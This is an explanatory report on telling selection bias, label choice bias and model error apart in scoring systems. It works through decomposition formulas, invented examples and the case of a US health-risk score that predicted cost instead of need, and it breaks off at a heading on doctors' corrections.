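# Selection bias versus algorithmic bias: telling whether unfair outcomes come from the model or from the objective it was optimised for

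## Three sources of an unfair outcome: the model, the target and the data

Algorithmic bias usually means that a computer system that helps people make decisions gives systematically worse results to one group than to another. Hospitals, lenders, employers and courts use such systems to give each patient, applicant or defendant a score that estimates some future event, and someone acts on that score. The model, which is the part that turns a person's records into a score, can predict badly for some groups. It can also predict well and still produce an unfair result if its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing. Finally, the records may leave out some people, or what happened to them, and statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias.

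The causes need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces because it was trained on too few photographs of women. She collects more, and the detector improves. The other has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, and it seldom picks women. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes. The model was trained on people's ratings of earlier candidates, so it learned to predict those opinions instead of the candidates' actual qualifications, and more ratings of the same kind could not correct it.

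### One decision, step by step

Suppose a health system has a few nurses who can give extra help to patients with complex illnesses, but far more such patients than the nurses can take on. The health system ranks the patients by a score. A difference between groups can enter at any step between setting the programme's purpose and a nurse's first phone call.

Before using any data, someone has to decide what the score should predict. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this the ideal target in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations and regulators. For a programme of this kind, they describe it as health needs for which extra help can make a difference. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, place meaningful but unobservable variables like this one in a "construct space", separate from the data. Inequality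 can begin with the choice of goal. A health system that wants its nurses to reduce hospital bills will rank patients differently from one that wants them to relieve illness, and refining the model later will not settle which goal is right.

The ideal target is often a prediction of what would happen under conditions slightly different from the real ones. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, discusses a 1995 project in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit. One model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The death records were accurate, but doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care.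 Similarly, in the nurse programme, a patient who stayed well last year because a nurse was already calling will look like someone who doesn't need a nurse.

Next the developers pick a *label*, the recorded variable that the model will predict. Health records have no column for "need", so developers use a proxy label, such as next year's medical cost or the number of active chronic conditions. Random error in the label does little harm if there is enough data, but error that differs between groups, called label bias, is harmful. Suresh and Guttag describe several ways this happens. Some groups are observed more closely, so more of their events are recorded. Doctors misdiagnose some groups more often; women, for instance, more often go undiagnosed when the diagnosis relies on self-reported pain. A label may also capture only one aspect of something broader, as grade averages do for success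 at college. If the developers passed over a better label that was available, the fault is label choice bias.

The sample can also lead to unfair outcomes. The health system can train a model only on people it has records for, and people who could not get to a clinic have few or none. Some datasets also hold outcomes only for people who received a certain decision, a problem known as selective labels. Even with a representative sample, a model can perform poorly for a small group, because a group that makes up 5% of the population makes up only about 5% of the sample, which leaves few examples to learn from.

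The *features* are the model's inputs, such as age, past diagnoses, prescriptions or postcode. A postcode can reveal race or income, which makes it a proxy feature, and whether a condition has been diagnosed depends on the patient's access to a doctor. Removing such inputs is a common first remedy, but a weak one when the label is the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues report that a model trained on cost used no race or income variables and still accurately predicted the cost differences between Black and White patients. If the label is close to the ideal target, they would consider leaving race in because it can help the model predict need.

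Training adjusts the model to make its average error on the label as small as possible, using a rule called the loss function to score the errors. The label and the loss function together make up the *objective*. The largest group has the most weight in an average, so minimising the average error favours the majority, as *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (2020) points out. The form of the model also matters. For example, HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, varies in complicated ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single formula for everyone may suit no group well even when all groups are equally represented.

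The finished model then scores new patients, who may differ from those in the training data; a model fitted in Boston may do worse in Indianapolis. The health system sets a threshold, such as the top few percent of scores, and patients above it get a place with a nurse. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In an emergency department, a quick look at a patient who turns out to be fine does little harm, so Obermeyer and colleagues would worry most about missed cases. But giving a nurse's place to someone who does not need it takes that place from a patient who does.

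Finally, the person who makes the decision can introduce unfairness. A doctor may overrule the score more readily for some patients than for others, or an organisation may use it for a purpose its developers never tested. For example, courts have used tools built to predict future crime when they help decide how long a sentence should be. Suresh and Guttag class this as deployment bias.

Flaws in the ideal target or the label are target problems, flaws in the sample are data problems, and flaws in the features or training are mostly model problems. The threshold and the human decision fall outside these three sources, and an investigator who looks only at the score will miss them. Not every gap between groups is evidence of a fault. If one group really is sicker, a good score should result in more nurses for that group.

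### "Selection bias" and "algorithmic bias"

In statistics, selection bias concerns which people, or which people's outcomes, got into the data. Suresh and Guttag use a simple definition, in which the training data and the population have different distributions. Epidemiologists use a stricter one. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traces the many forms to a single structure, in which researchers condition on a common effect of two variables. One variable is the exposure or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. Presence in a hospital's records is such a common effect, since both illness and good insurance bring people in. Among people on record, the poorly insured can then look sicker than the well insured, even if the two groups are equally sick in the town as a whole.

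IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, warns that people often confuse selection bias with a lack of representativeness. The classic study of smoking and lung cancer followed British doctors, who were not a random sample of the public, but this did not make its findings less valid. A scoring system needs a representative sample more than a study of causes does, because it has to be accurate for every kind of person it will score. In this report, selection bias therefore includes unrepresentative samples as well as the cases epidemiologists use the term for.

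Choosing cost as the label is a selection in the everyday sense, which is one reason a badly chosen target gets confused with selection bias. Some technical terms also cover both problems. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists five sources of "target variable bias", including errors in measuring the outcome, selective labels and selection bias. The grouping is reasonable, since all of them can make what a model predicts differ from what decision makers want to know, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to collect data on new patients or a new label. From here on, *selection bias* means only the selection of people and outcomes into the data, and *label choice bias* means a badly chosen target.

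In the narrow sense, "algorithmic bias" is bias that the algorithm alone adds and that is absent from the input data. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) includes this sense in its list of biases. In the broad sense, the term covers any unfair result of a computer system in use. People arguing about algorithmic bias often use different senses without noticing. In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that such systems are biased when their data is biased, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

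Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that better data is not always the answer. School boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. No dataset was wrong, so better data would not have helped. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference registration desk, but it became discriminatory when used to allocate something scarce. Stinson also separates where a bias sits from who is responsible for it. This distinction is useful because finding a fault in a dataset does not clear the people who chose it.

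This report uses *algorithmic bias* in the broad sense and *model error* for faults of prediction. Model error is the difference between a model's prediction and the true average of the label it predicts. It does not quite match Mehrabi and colleagues' narrow sense of algorithmic bias, because a model can also err when its sample is too small. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recommends that anyone who calls a system biased, in either sense, should also name the standard it violates and explain why the violation is good or bad.

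### Missing the right target, or hitting the wrong one

Obermeyer and colleagues' stated standard is that two people with the same score should have the same basic needs, whatever their skin colour. They sort failures into two categories. In the first, a system has the right target but is inaccurate for some groups. Their example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the light the skin absorbs. Blood oxygen is what doctors want to know, but the devices performed poorly for Black patients, probably because their makers had calibrated them mainly on White ones.

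In the second category, the system is optimised for the wrong target. The leading example is a family of health-risk scores that predicted cost instead of need. Measuring accuracy against the label does not reveal this failure, because the model may predict that label very well for every group. To detect it, someone has to state the ideal target and compare the scores with it.

The authors found the second category far more common. They base this on their work with dozens of organisations in and around health care and give no systematic count, so it is better evidence that the problem is widespread than of its exact share. The first category also combines two sources. An oximeter can fail because its formula is too crude to work for all skin tones or because the people who tuned it had too few dark-skinned patients, and the remedy depends on the cause.

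### Three ways to measure a gap

Auditors use a few measures to describe gaps between groups. Let G be a person's group, S the score, D the decision (1 for a place with the nurse, 0 for none) and Y some outcome (1 if it occurs).

- The *selection rate* is the share of a group that gets a place, P(D = 1 | G).
- *Calibration by group* holds when people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group, so that E[Y | S, G] does not depend on G. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, define a stricter form, in which that average must also equal the score itself.
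- *Error rates by group* start from the outcome. The false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G), is the share of people with the outcome whom the system passes over. The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), is the share of people without it who get a place anyway.

Calibration and error rates are both calculated using Y, so they depend on what the auditor uses for Y. In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and patients in B receive less care for the same illness. Each patient's score is either high or low, and the 100 patients in each group with a high score get a place. In each group, 100 patients turn out to have high costs, and 70 of them had a high score. But 100 patients in A have high need, of whom 70 had a high score, while 180 patients in B have high need, of whom 90 had a high score.

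| Measure | A, against cost | B, against cost | A, against need | B, against need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Outcome among high scorers | 70% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Outcome among low scorers | 3% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

The system meets every measure of equality when the outcome is cost. When the outcome is need, patients in B are more likely to be seriously ill than patients in A at either score, and the programme leaves out half the people in B who need it. The patients, scores and decisions are identical in both halves of the table. The selection rate is also the same in both because it doesn't depend on the outcome. That makes it easy to compute when good outcome data is lacking, but selecting 10% of each group is a poor kind of equality when one group has nearly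 twice as many people in need.

The measures can also conflict. Mitchell and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that among defendants rated high-risk, about the same share of each race was arrested again. Both were correct. When an outcome is more common in one group than in the other and prediction is imperfect, a score cannot both have equal error rates and be calibrated. (The score in the table meets both conditions for cost only because high costs are equally common in A and B.) Both sides had checked the score against re-arrest. Where police arrest one group more readily for the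 same conduct, neither calculation measures how often the score was wrong about crime.

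## Splitting a gap between groups into its sources

A gap between two groups' average scores is usually the sum of several smaller gaps, which may point in different directions. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) traces labour economists' standard method for splitting pay gaps to work by Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder in the early 1970s. This method splits the gap in average wages between, say, men and women into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and a part due to differences in what each group earns for the same characteristics. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) applies the same kind of decomposition to a scoring system's predictions.

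### Need, label and prediction

Let N be the ideal target, such as a patient's need for care, and L the label. The label equals the ideal target plus a measurement error M, so L = N + M. This is true by definition, because M is simply whatever the label gets wrong. Averaging within a group G gives

E[L | G] = E[N | G] + E[M | G]

The model's average score for the group, E[S | G], may in turn differ from the group's average label. Rambachan and colleagues call this difference estimation error, which is another name for model error. If e(G) stands for it, then

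E[S | G] = E[N | G] + E[M | G] + e(G)

Subtracting group A's equation from group B's gives the gap in average predictions:

E[S | B] − E[S | A] = (E[N | B] − E[N | A]) + (E[M | B] − E[M | A]) + (e(B) − e(A))

The three brackets are the difference in base rates, the label bias and the difference in model error. An error of the same size in both groups cancels out, so if the label understated everyone's need by 3 points, the label bias would be zero.

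In an invented example, average need is 10 points in group A and 12 in group B. On average, the label matches A's need but understates B's by 3 points. The model predicts A's average label correctly and overpredicts B's by 0.5 points.

| | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average need | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Measurement error | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Average label | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Model error | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
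| Average prediction | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

The gap in predictions is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5. B's patients are sicker and should score 2 points higher than A's, so the system is off by 2.5 points even though the gap is small. Adding half a point to B's scores would make the averages equal but leave B 2 points short. Improving the model until it predicted the label perfectly would remove the half-point error that favours B, widening the gap to −1 and leaving B 3 points short.

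*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) describes the same kind of cancellation in medical image classifiers. It measures how much of the difference between groups in individual features' contributions disappears when a model adds those contributions up. The paper uses this measure only as a diagnostic, because a model with little cancellation can still have large gaps in feature contributions.

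Cancellation also occurs in real decisions. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, a raw gap of 13 to 14 percentage points. The gap grew to about 15 points after adjusting for each person's estimated risk of carrying a weapon. The White people whom police stopped were on average more likely to be armed, so the raw gap understated the unequal treatment.

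### Outcome, inputs and training

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, splits the gap more finely in an appendix. Its example is an employer choosing among applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. A complete description of an applicant is x, and the applicant's true productivity is f(x). The algorithm's designers do not know f, so they choose an outcome measure g(x). They also see only a reduced record of each applicant, r(x), and need a function h that turns this record into a prediction. They estimate h from training data, which gives them a function t. The applicant's score is t(r(x)), or t∘r for short.

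For any function v, let D(v) be its average in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. (D here means a difference, not a decision.) If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of the two groups with description x, then D(v) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x). The gap in scores is

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

- D(f) is the gap in true productivity, which Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage.
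- D(g) − D(f) comes from the choice of outcome. A data-entry firm might measure output by hours at work, which can put women at a disadvantage if they do more at home.
- D(h∘r) − D(g) comes from the choice of inputs. A firm might record which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there, and so miss the strong students from poorly funded schools.
- D(t∘r) − D(h∘r) comes from the training procedure, including the choice of people in the training data.

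Every term on the right except D(t∘r) is added once and subtracted once, so the equation holds for any choice of functions. Structural disadvantage is what remains after subtracting the contributions of the three design choices from the gap in scores.

The outcome term is the label bias of the 2020 formula, with the sign reversed because the subtraction runs the other way. The input and training terms add up to the difference in model error, D(t∘r) − D(g). Neither formula has a separate term for selection bias. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only the women who interviewed badly. A model trained on the people he hired may predict their performance well and still underrate women who apply. This error shows up in the formula only if the averages cover all applicants, and it could be zero if they are calculated from the employer's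 own records.

### Whether the order matters

The 2019 formula changes the outcome first, then the inputs, then the training. The order doesn't affect the total, but it can affect each change's share of it. For example, consider a model that knows only whether a patient lives in the north or south of town, with the same needs and labels as in the example above. The groups are the same size. Three quarters of B live in the north and three quarters of A in the south, and within each group neither need nor the label depends on where people live. This example ignores training errors.

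A model trained on need would predict 11.5 for everyone in the north and 10.5 for everyone in the south. Its predictions would average 11.25 for B and 10.75 for A, a gap of 0.5. The same calculation for a model trained on the label gives a gap of −0.25.

| Gap in average prediction, B minus A | Full information | Neighbourhood only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on need | +2 | +0.5 |
| Trained on the label | −1 | −0.25 |

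Both routes end at the same system and take the gap from +2 to −0.25. Changing the label first attributes −3 to the label and +0.75 to the inputs, while changing the inputs first attributes −0.75 to the label and −1.5 to the inputs. The label's share is four times as large on the first route because neighbourhood only partly reveals group membership. A model limited to neighbourhood therefore passes on only a quarter of any average difference between the groups, including the difference in measurement error. If the inputs included group membership, the best predictions would match each group's average label, and the order of these two steps would not matter.

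Banks face the same problem when they explain why this year's loss forecast differs from last year's. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe how analysts replace one input at a time and record each change in the forecast. Whatever order they use, the changes add up to the whole difference, but when inputs interact, the share assigned to each one depends on the order. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that theory gives no reason to prefer one order to another. A common remedy, the Shapley value, averages each input's contribution over all orders. In the neighbourhood example, it assigns −1.875 to the label and −0.375 to the inputs.

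The average is a convention for dividing up the interaction, and it requires running every combination. One of these combinations is a model trained on need with neighbourhood as its only input, which nobody can build without records of need. An advantage of Kleinberg and colleagues' order is that it follows the sequence in which designers usually make their choices. But anyone who claims, for example, that "most of the gap comes from the label" should also report the order that produced this result.

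The 2020 formula avoids this problem because it adds up averages instead of switching choices on and off. But its terms do not predict the effect of a repair. If the developers replaced the label and retrained the model, the new model would have its own errors, and B's extra half point might disappear or grow. Fortin and colleagues similarly warn that decompositions in wage studies measure how much each factor contributes in an accounting sense but do not explain the mechanism.

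### What the data can identify

An investigator who has the labels and the predictions can calculate two of the numbers in the example, the gap in average labels (−1) and the difference in model error (+0.5). This requires labels for everyone the system will score, or for a representative sample of them.

The data cannot show how much of the −1 comes from base rates and how much from label bias. B's average label of 9 could mean a need of 12 understated by 3, a need of 9 measured correctly, or a need of 8 overstated by 1. The records would look the same in each case, and more records of the same kind would not help. Separating the two sources requires some measure of the ideal target or an assumption about it.

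*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) examines such assumptions. In its WYSIWYG ("what you see is what you get") worldview, the label matches the true outcome, so the whole −1 is a difference in base rates. Under the opposite assumption, that the groups have equal need, the whole −1 is label bias. The choice affects which fairness test makes sense. For example, under WYSIWYG, a model with equal error rates does not enlarge the existing disparity. In the example, both assumptions and any compromise between them are wrong, because they put the difference in need between −1 and 0 when it is actually +2.

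The split also depends on whose target counts as ideal. Rambachan and colleagues offer two readings of the health-risk score that predicted cost. In one, health has no obvious single measure, and the developers used cost for convenience. In the other, cost was the right outcome for hospitals and insurers seeking profit but the wrong one for society. If the label in the example were cost, an insurer interested only in cost would count the −1 as a base-rate difference with no label bias, while a public health agency working from the same records would find a label bias of −3.

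Even a good measure of need may not be on the same scale as the label. An investigator can't subtract a count of chronic conditions from a bill in dollars without first converting one into the other, so the estimated size of the label bias depends on the conversion.

Jung and colleagues had an easier case, since a frisk either turns up a weapon or does not. But they knew the result only for people who had been frisked, and officers could see things that the forms left out. They therefore calculated how much errors in their risk estimates could change the answer. When they deleted the recorded circumstances of each stop to simulate severely incomplete data, the risk estimates changed by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which is large given that only 1.7% of frisks find a weapon. With errors of that size, the gap in frisk rates would still be at least 7.5 points.

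### Averages and thresholds

Neither formula shows who gets a place with a nurse. Suppose half of A's patients score 6 and half score 14, while everyone in B scores 10. Both groups average 10, but with a threshold of 12, half of A and nobody in B would get places. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) therefore separates differences in groups' average predictions from differences in their spread, and shows that a model can remove the differences in average but keep those in spread.

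A threshold can also turn a tiny gap into a complete one. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that had hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that knows only an applicant's gender is as accurate as it can be when it gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. The past outcomes account for 2 percentage points of the resulting 100-point gap, and the threshold accounts for the other 98. In other cases a threshold makes a gap smaller.

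Averages can also hide errors within a group. If a model overestimates half of B and underestimates the other half by the same amount, B's average model error is zero, but the model may be useless for B. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) instead divides the gap in accuracy between groups into parts due to an inflexible model, unstable estimates and noise. *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) bounds that gap using differences between the groups in their labels and in the predictions for people with the same label. The gap in accuracy is different from the gap in the formulas above, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

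### Are base rates the algorithm's doing?

Rambachan and colleagues write that the base-rate difference comes from the socioeconomic context, "not the algorithm". Better training data and a better label can reduce the other two terms, but reducing this one requires changing the conditions that produce it. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly note that women do more child care than men, so a dataset in which women earn less may be accurate. Any well-calibrated model will reproduce such a difference, and an organisation that wants to offset it is using the algorithm to correct an injustice elsewhere rather than removing a bias the algorithm added.

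This is right as a statement about the model, since retraining it will not make B's patients less sick. The objection is that someone chose to deploy the system, and this choice turns a difference between groups into a difference in how an institution treats them.

Part of that choice is which base rate matters. Kleinberg and colleagues report data on 4,274 White and 469 Black students at US colleges. The gap between the groups was 16.5 percentage points for finishing a degree, 12.7 for a grade average of at least 2.75 and 17.3 for an average of at least 3.25. All three are plausible definitions of success, and a college that picks one also picks the size of the "structural" gap its model will reproduce. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company whose high-school diploma requirement for promotion shut out most Black employees and had little to do with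 job performance. The requirement made promotion depend on a difference in schooling that the company had not caused.

A base rate does not show how a difference between groups arose, and sometimes the organisation helped to cause it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm whose hostile workplace lowers the productivity of the women it employs. The productivity records are accurate, and a model trained on them will correctly predict that women will do worse there. The formula would class this as a base-rate difference, although the firm could change it. The cause may also lie with another institution. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the example of biased policing, which leaves Black applicants with more criminal records and so makes a race-neutral hiring rule produce unequal results. The version published in 2025 reports a field experiment showing how racial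 discrimination can build up over several rounds of hiring.

People also choose what follows from a high score. A group with a higher base rate gets more help in the nurse programme but more detention in a bail court. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues that criminal justice officials should respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever they can, and that a risk they cannot measure without racial distortion cannot justify coercion. Under such a policy, the same difference in base rates could bring a disadvantaged group more help.

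Despite this objection, acting on a base-rate difference can still be fair. A hospital that ignored B's greater need in order to equalise scores would harm B. It is harder to say how much disparity a real difference can justify. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes a middle position. If everyone in one group had a 99% chance of reoffending and everyone in the other a 1% chance, the difference could justify treating the groups very differently, but a small difference that straddles a threshold could not. Plecko and Bareinboim make a related distinction in US discrimination law, which lets employers defend some unequal results as a business necessity. A weak version of that defence would let a decision maker pass on a difference that exists in the true outcome but not enlarge it with a threshold, while a strong version would allow both. They leave the choice to regulators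 and system designers because it cannot be made from the data.

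## The health-risk score that predicted cost instead of need

The best-documented case of label choice bias is a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the score's inputs, its predictions, the label its developers had trained it on, and records of the patients' later costs and health. With these data, which outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product, they could check the score against both cost and illness.

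### The programme and its score

Health systems use the score to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

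The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Many appeared in more than one year, which gave 11,929 yearly records for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. About 71% of patients had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

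The model used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers left race out. The model predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw further information about each patient and considered whether they would benefit.

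Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, 58% more than the White average of 1.20, but their average risk score was only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. They also cost only 12% more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. Someone who looked only at average scores and costs would miss the difference in illness and might think the score slightly favoured Black patients.

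### Three comparisons

Obermeyer and colleagues first compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. The score was therefore not calibrated for illness across the two groups.

A model that predicted costs badly for Black patients could produce a gap like this, so the next step was to compare the scores with actual costs. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, a difference of 3%. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of 4%. The model slightly underpredicted Black patients' costs, but an error this small cannot explain a 26% difference in illness.

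Finally, they compared the costs of equally sick patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year.

The following table shows why the researchers needed all three comparisons. The first two rows describe what each fault would produce on its own.

| | Illness at equal scores | Cost at equal scores | Cost at equal illness |
|---|---|---|---|
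| Model underpredicts Black patients' costs | Black patients sicker | Black patients cost more | About equal |
| Cost understates Black patients' need | Black patients sicker | About equal | Black patients cost less |
| Result of the study | 4.8 conditions against 3.8 | 3–4% higher for Black patients | $1,801 lower for Black patients |

Under either fault, Black patients would be sicker than White patients with the same score, so the first comparison cannot show which fault is present. The second comparison largely rules out the possibility that the model mispredicts its label. The third shows how a model can predict cost well but measure illness poorly.

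Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give the same score, $8,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. More data or a more flexible model would not separate these two patients, because their costs are the same. Adding race to the inputs would not separate them either, because it would only help the model predict spending, which is lower for Black patients with the same number of conditions.

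The formula for splitting a gap into its sources gives a rough estimate of each. Black patients cost $902 more on average. If they cost $1,801 less at equal illness, their greater illness must have added about $2,700. The number of conditions is an incomplete measure of need, but the calculation suggests that a smaller difference in average cost, in the opposite direction, hid a large label bias.

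Lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues describe two other sets of causes from earlier research. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic, taking time off work or finding child care. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination, doctors' perceptions of Black patients or patients' distrust of the health system. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The 2019 study did not measure how much each cause contributed, but it found that Black patients had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and specialist visits, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

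### Changing only the label

If the label is responsible, replacing it should change who gets the highest scores, even if everything else stays the same. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method for each and excluding race. One predicted total cost. Another predicted avoidable cost, the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted health, measured as the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained the models on a random two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

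The table describes the roughly 3% of patients each model scored highest. The middle columns show these patients' share of all the cost or illness in the test data.

| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
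| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict. Compared with the total-cost model, the chronic-conditions model selected patients who accounted for about a quarter less of all spending but two fifths more of all active conditions. Their share of avoidable cost was only half a percentage point lower. The patients selected by the avoidable-cost model accounted for 2.3 percentage points less of total cost than those selected by the total-cost model, but 2.8 points more of avoidable cost and 2.5 points more of chronic conditions.

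The researchers consider the three models' performance similar across outcomes. That is fair for avoidable cost, but an organisation that wanted to find its most expensive patients would notice the loss of a quarter of their spending. It is less clear whether a care management programme should look for those patients, even if its purpose is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, but increase some other costs, such as primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is closer to what such a programme can reduce, and choosing it instead of total cost raised the Black share of the top group by half.

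The Black share of selected patients varied far more than predictive performance did. It nearly doubled, from 14.1% with the total-cost model to 26.7% with the chronic-conditions model. Because the models differed only in their labels, this is direct evidence that the choice of label affects who gets help. It doesn't show that 26.7% is the correct share. Chronic conditions are preferable as a label because they are closer to the programme's purpose, not because they select more Black patients.

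Comparing selection rates would have missed the problem here too. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, so even the total-cost model selected them somewhat more often than White patients. It still selected them less often than their illness warranted.

### The simulated rise to 46.5%

The study's best-known figure is a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile. This figure comes from a separate simulation that involved no retraining, so it does not measure the effect of a better label.

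The simulation started with the commercial score and its threshold. The researchers compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally healthy in both groups.

This procedure measured how unequally the original score treated equally sick Black and White patients at the threshold. It used patients' recorded conditions instead of predicting them, so it avoided the errors that any real model would make. It also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so a White patient with many conditions and a low score could not move above the threshold. The 46.5% is therefore not the share that would result from ranking everyone by illness.

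Black patients made up 17.7% of the top group under the commercial model, which was trained on national data, and 14.1% under the total-cost model trained at the hospital. The effect of changing the label is the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% between the hospital-trained models. Subtracting 17.7% from 26.7% would mix the effect of the label with the effect of different training data.

### The manufacturer's replication

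The original analysis used data from one hospital, whose patients might be unusual. The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure of bias, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The replication is more convincing because the manufacturer had little to gain from confirming a fault in its own product.

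The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The inputs still included costs, and cost was still part of the label, although PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* described this as a new algorithm that used biological instead of financial data.

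This result shows that developers could remove most of the measured disparity without adding race to the model or inventing a new statistical technique. But the test favoured the new label, because the label included a measure of health and the researchers judged it by how well the scores matched health. A smaller excess of recorded conditions also does not show that differences in, for example, blood pressure shrank by the same proportion. The paper describes using an improved measure in a future version of the product as a goal, so the 84% figure comes from an experiment rather than a change in patients' care.

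UnitedHealth responded publicly that the researchers had found the cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. This is accurate and restates the second of the three comparisons. The company added that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. In a letter dated 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner asked the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the letter as calling the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The company was defending how well the model predicted its label, while the regulators were objecting to what happened when hospitals used that prediction to judge need.

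### How much doctors corrected

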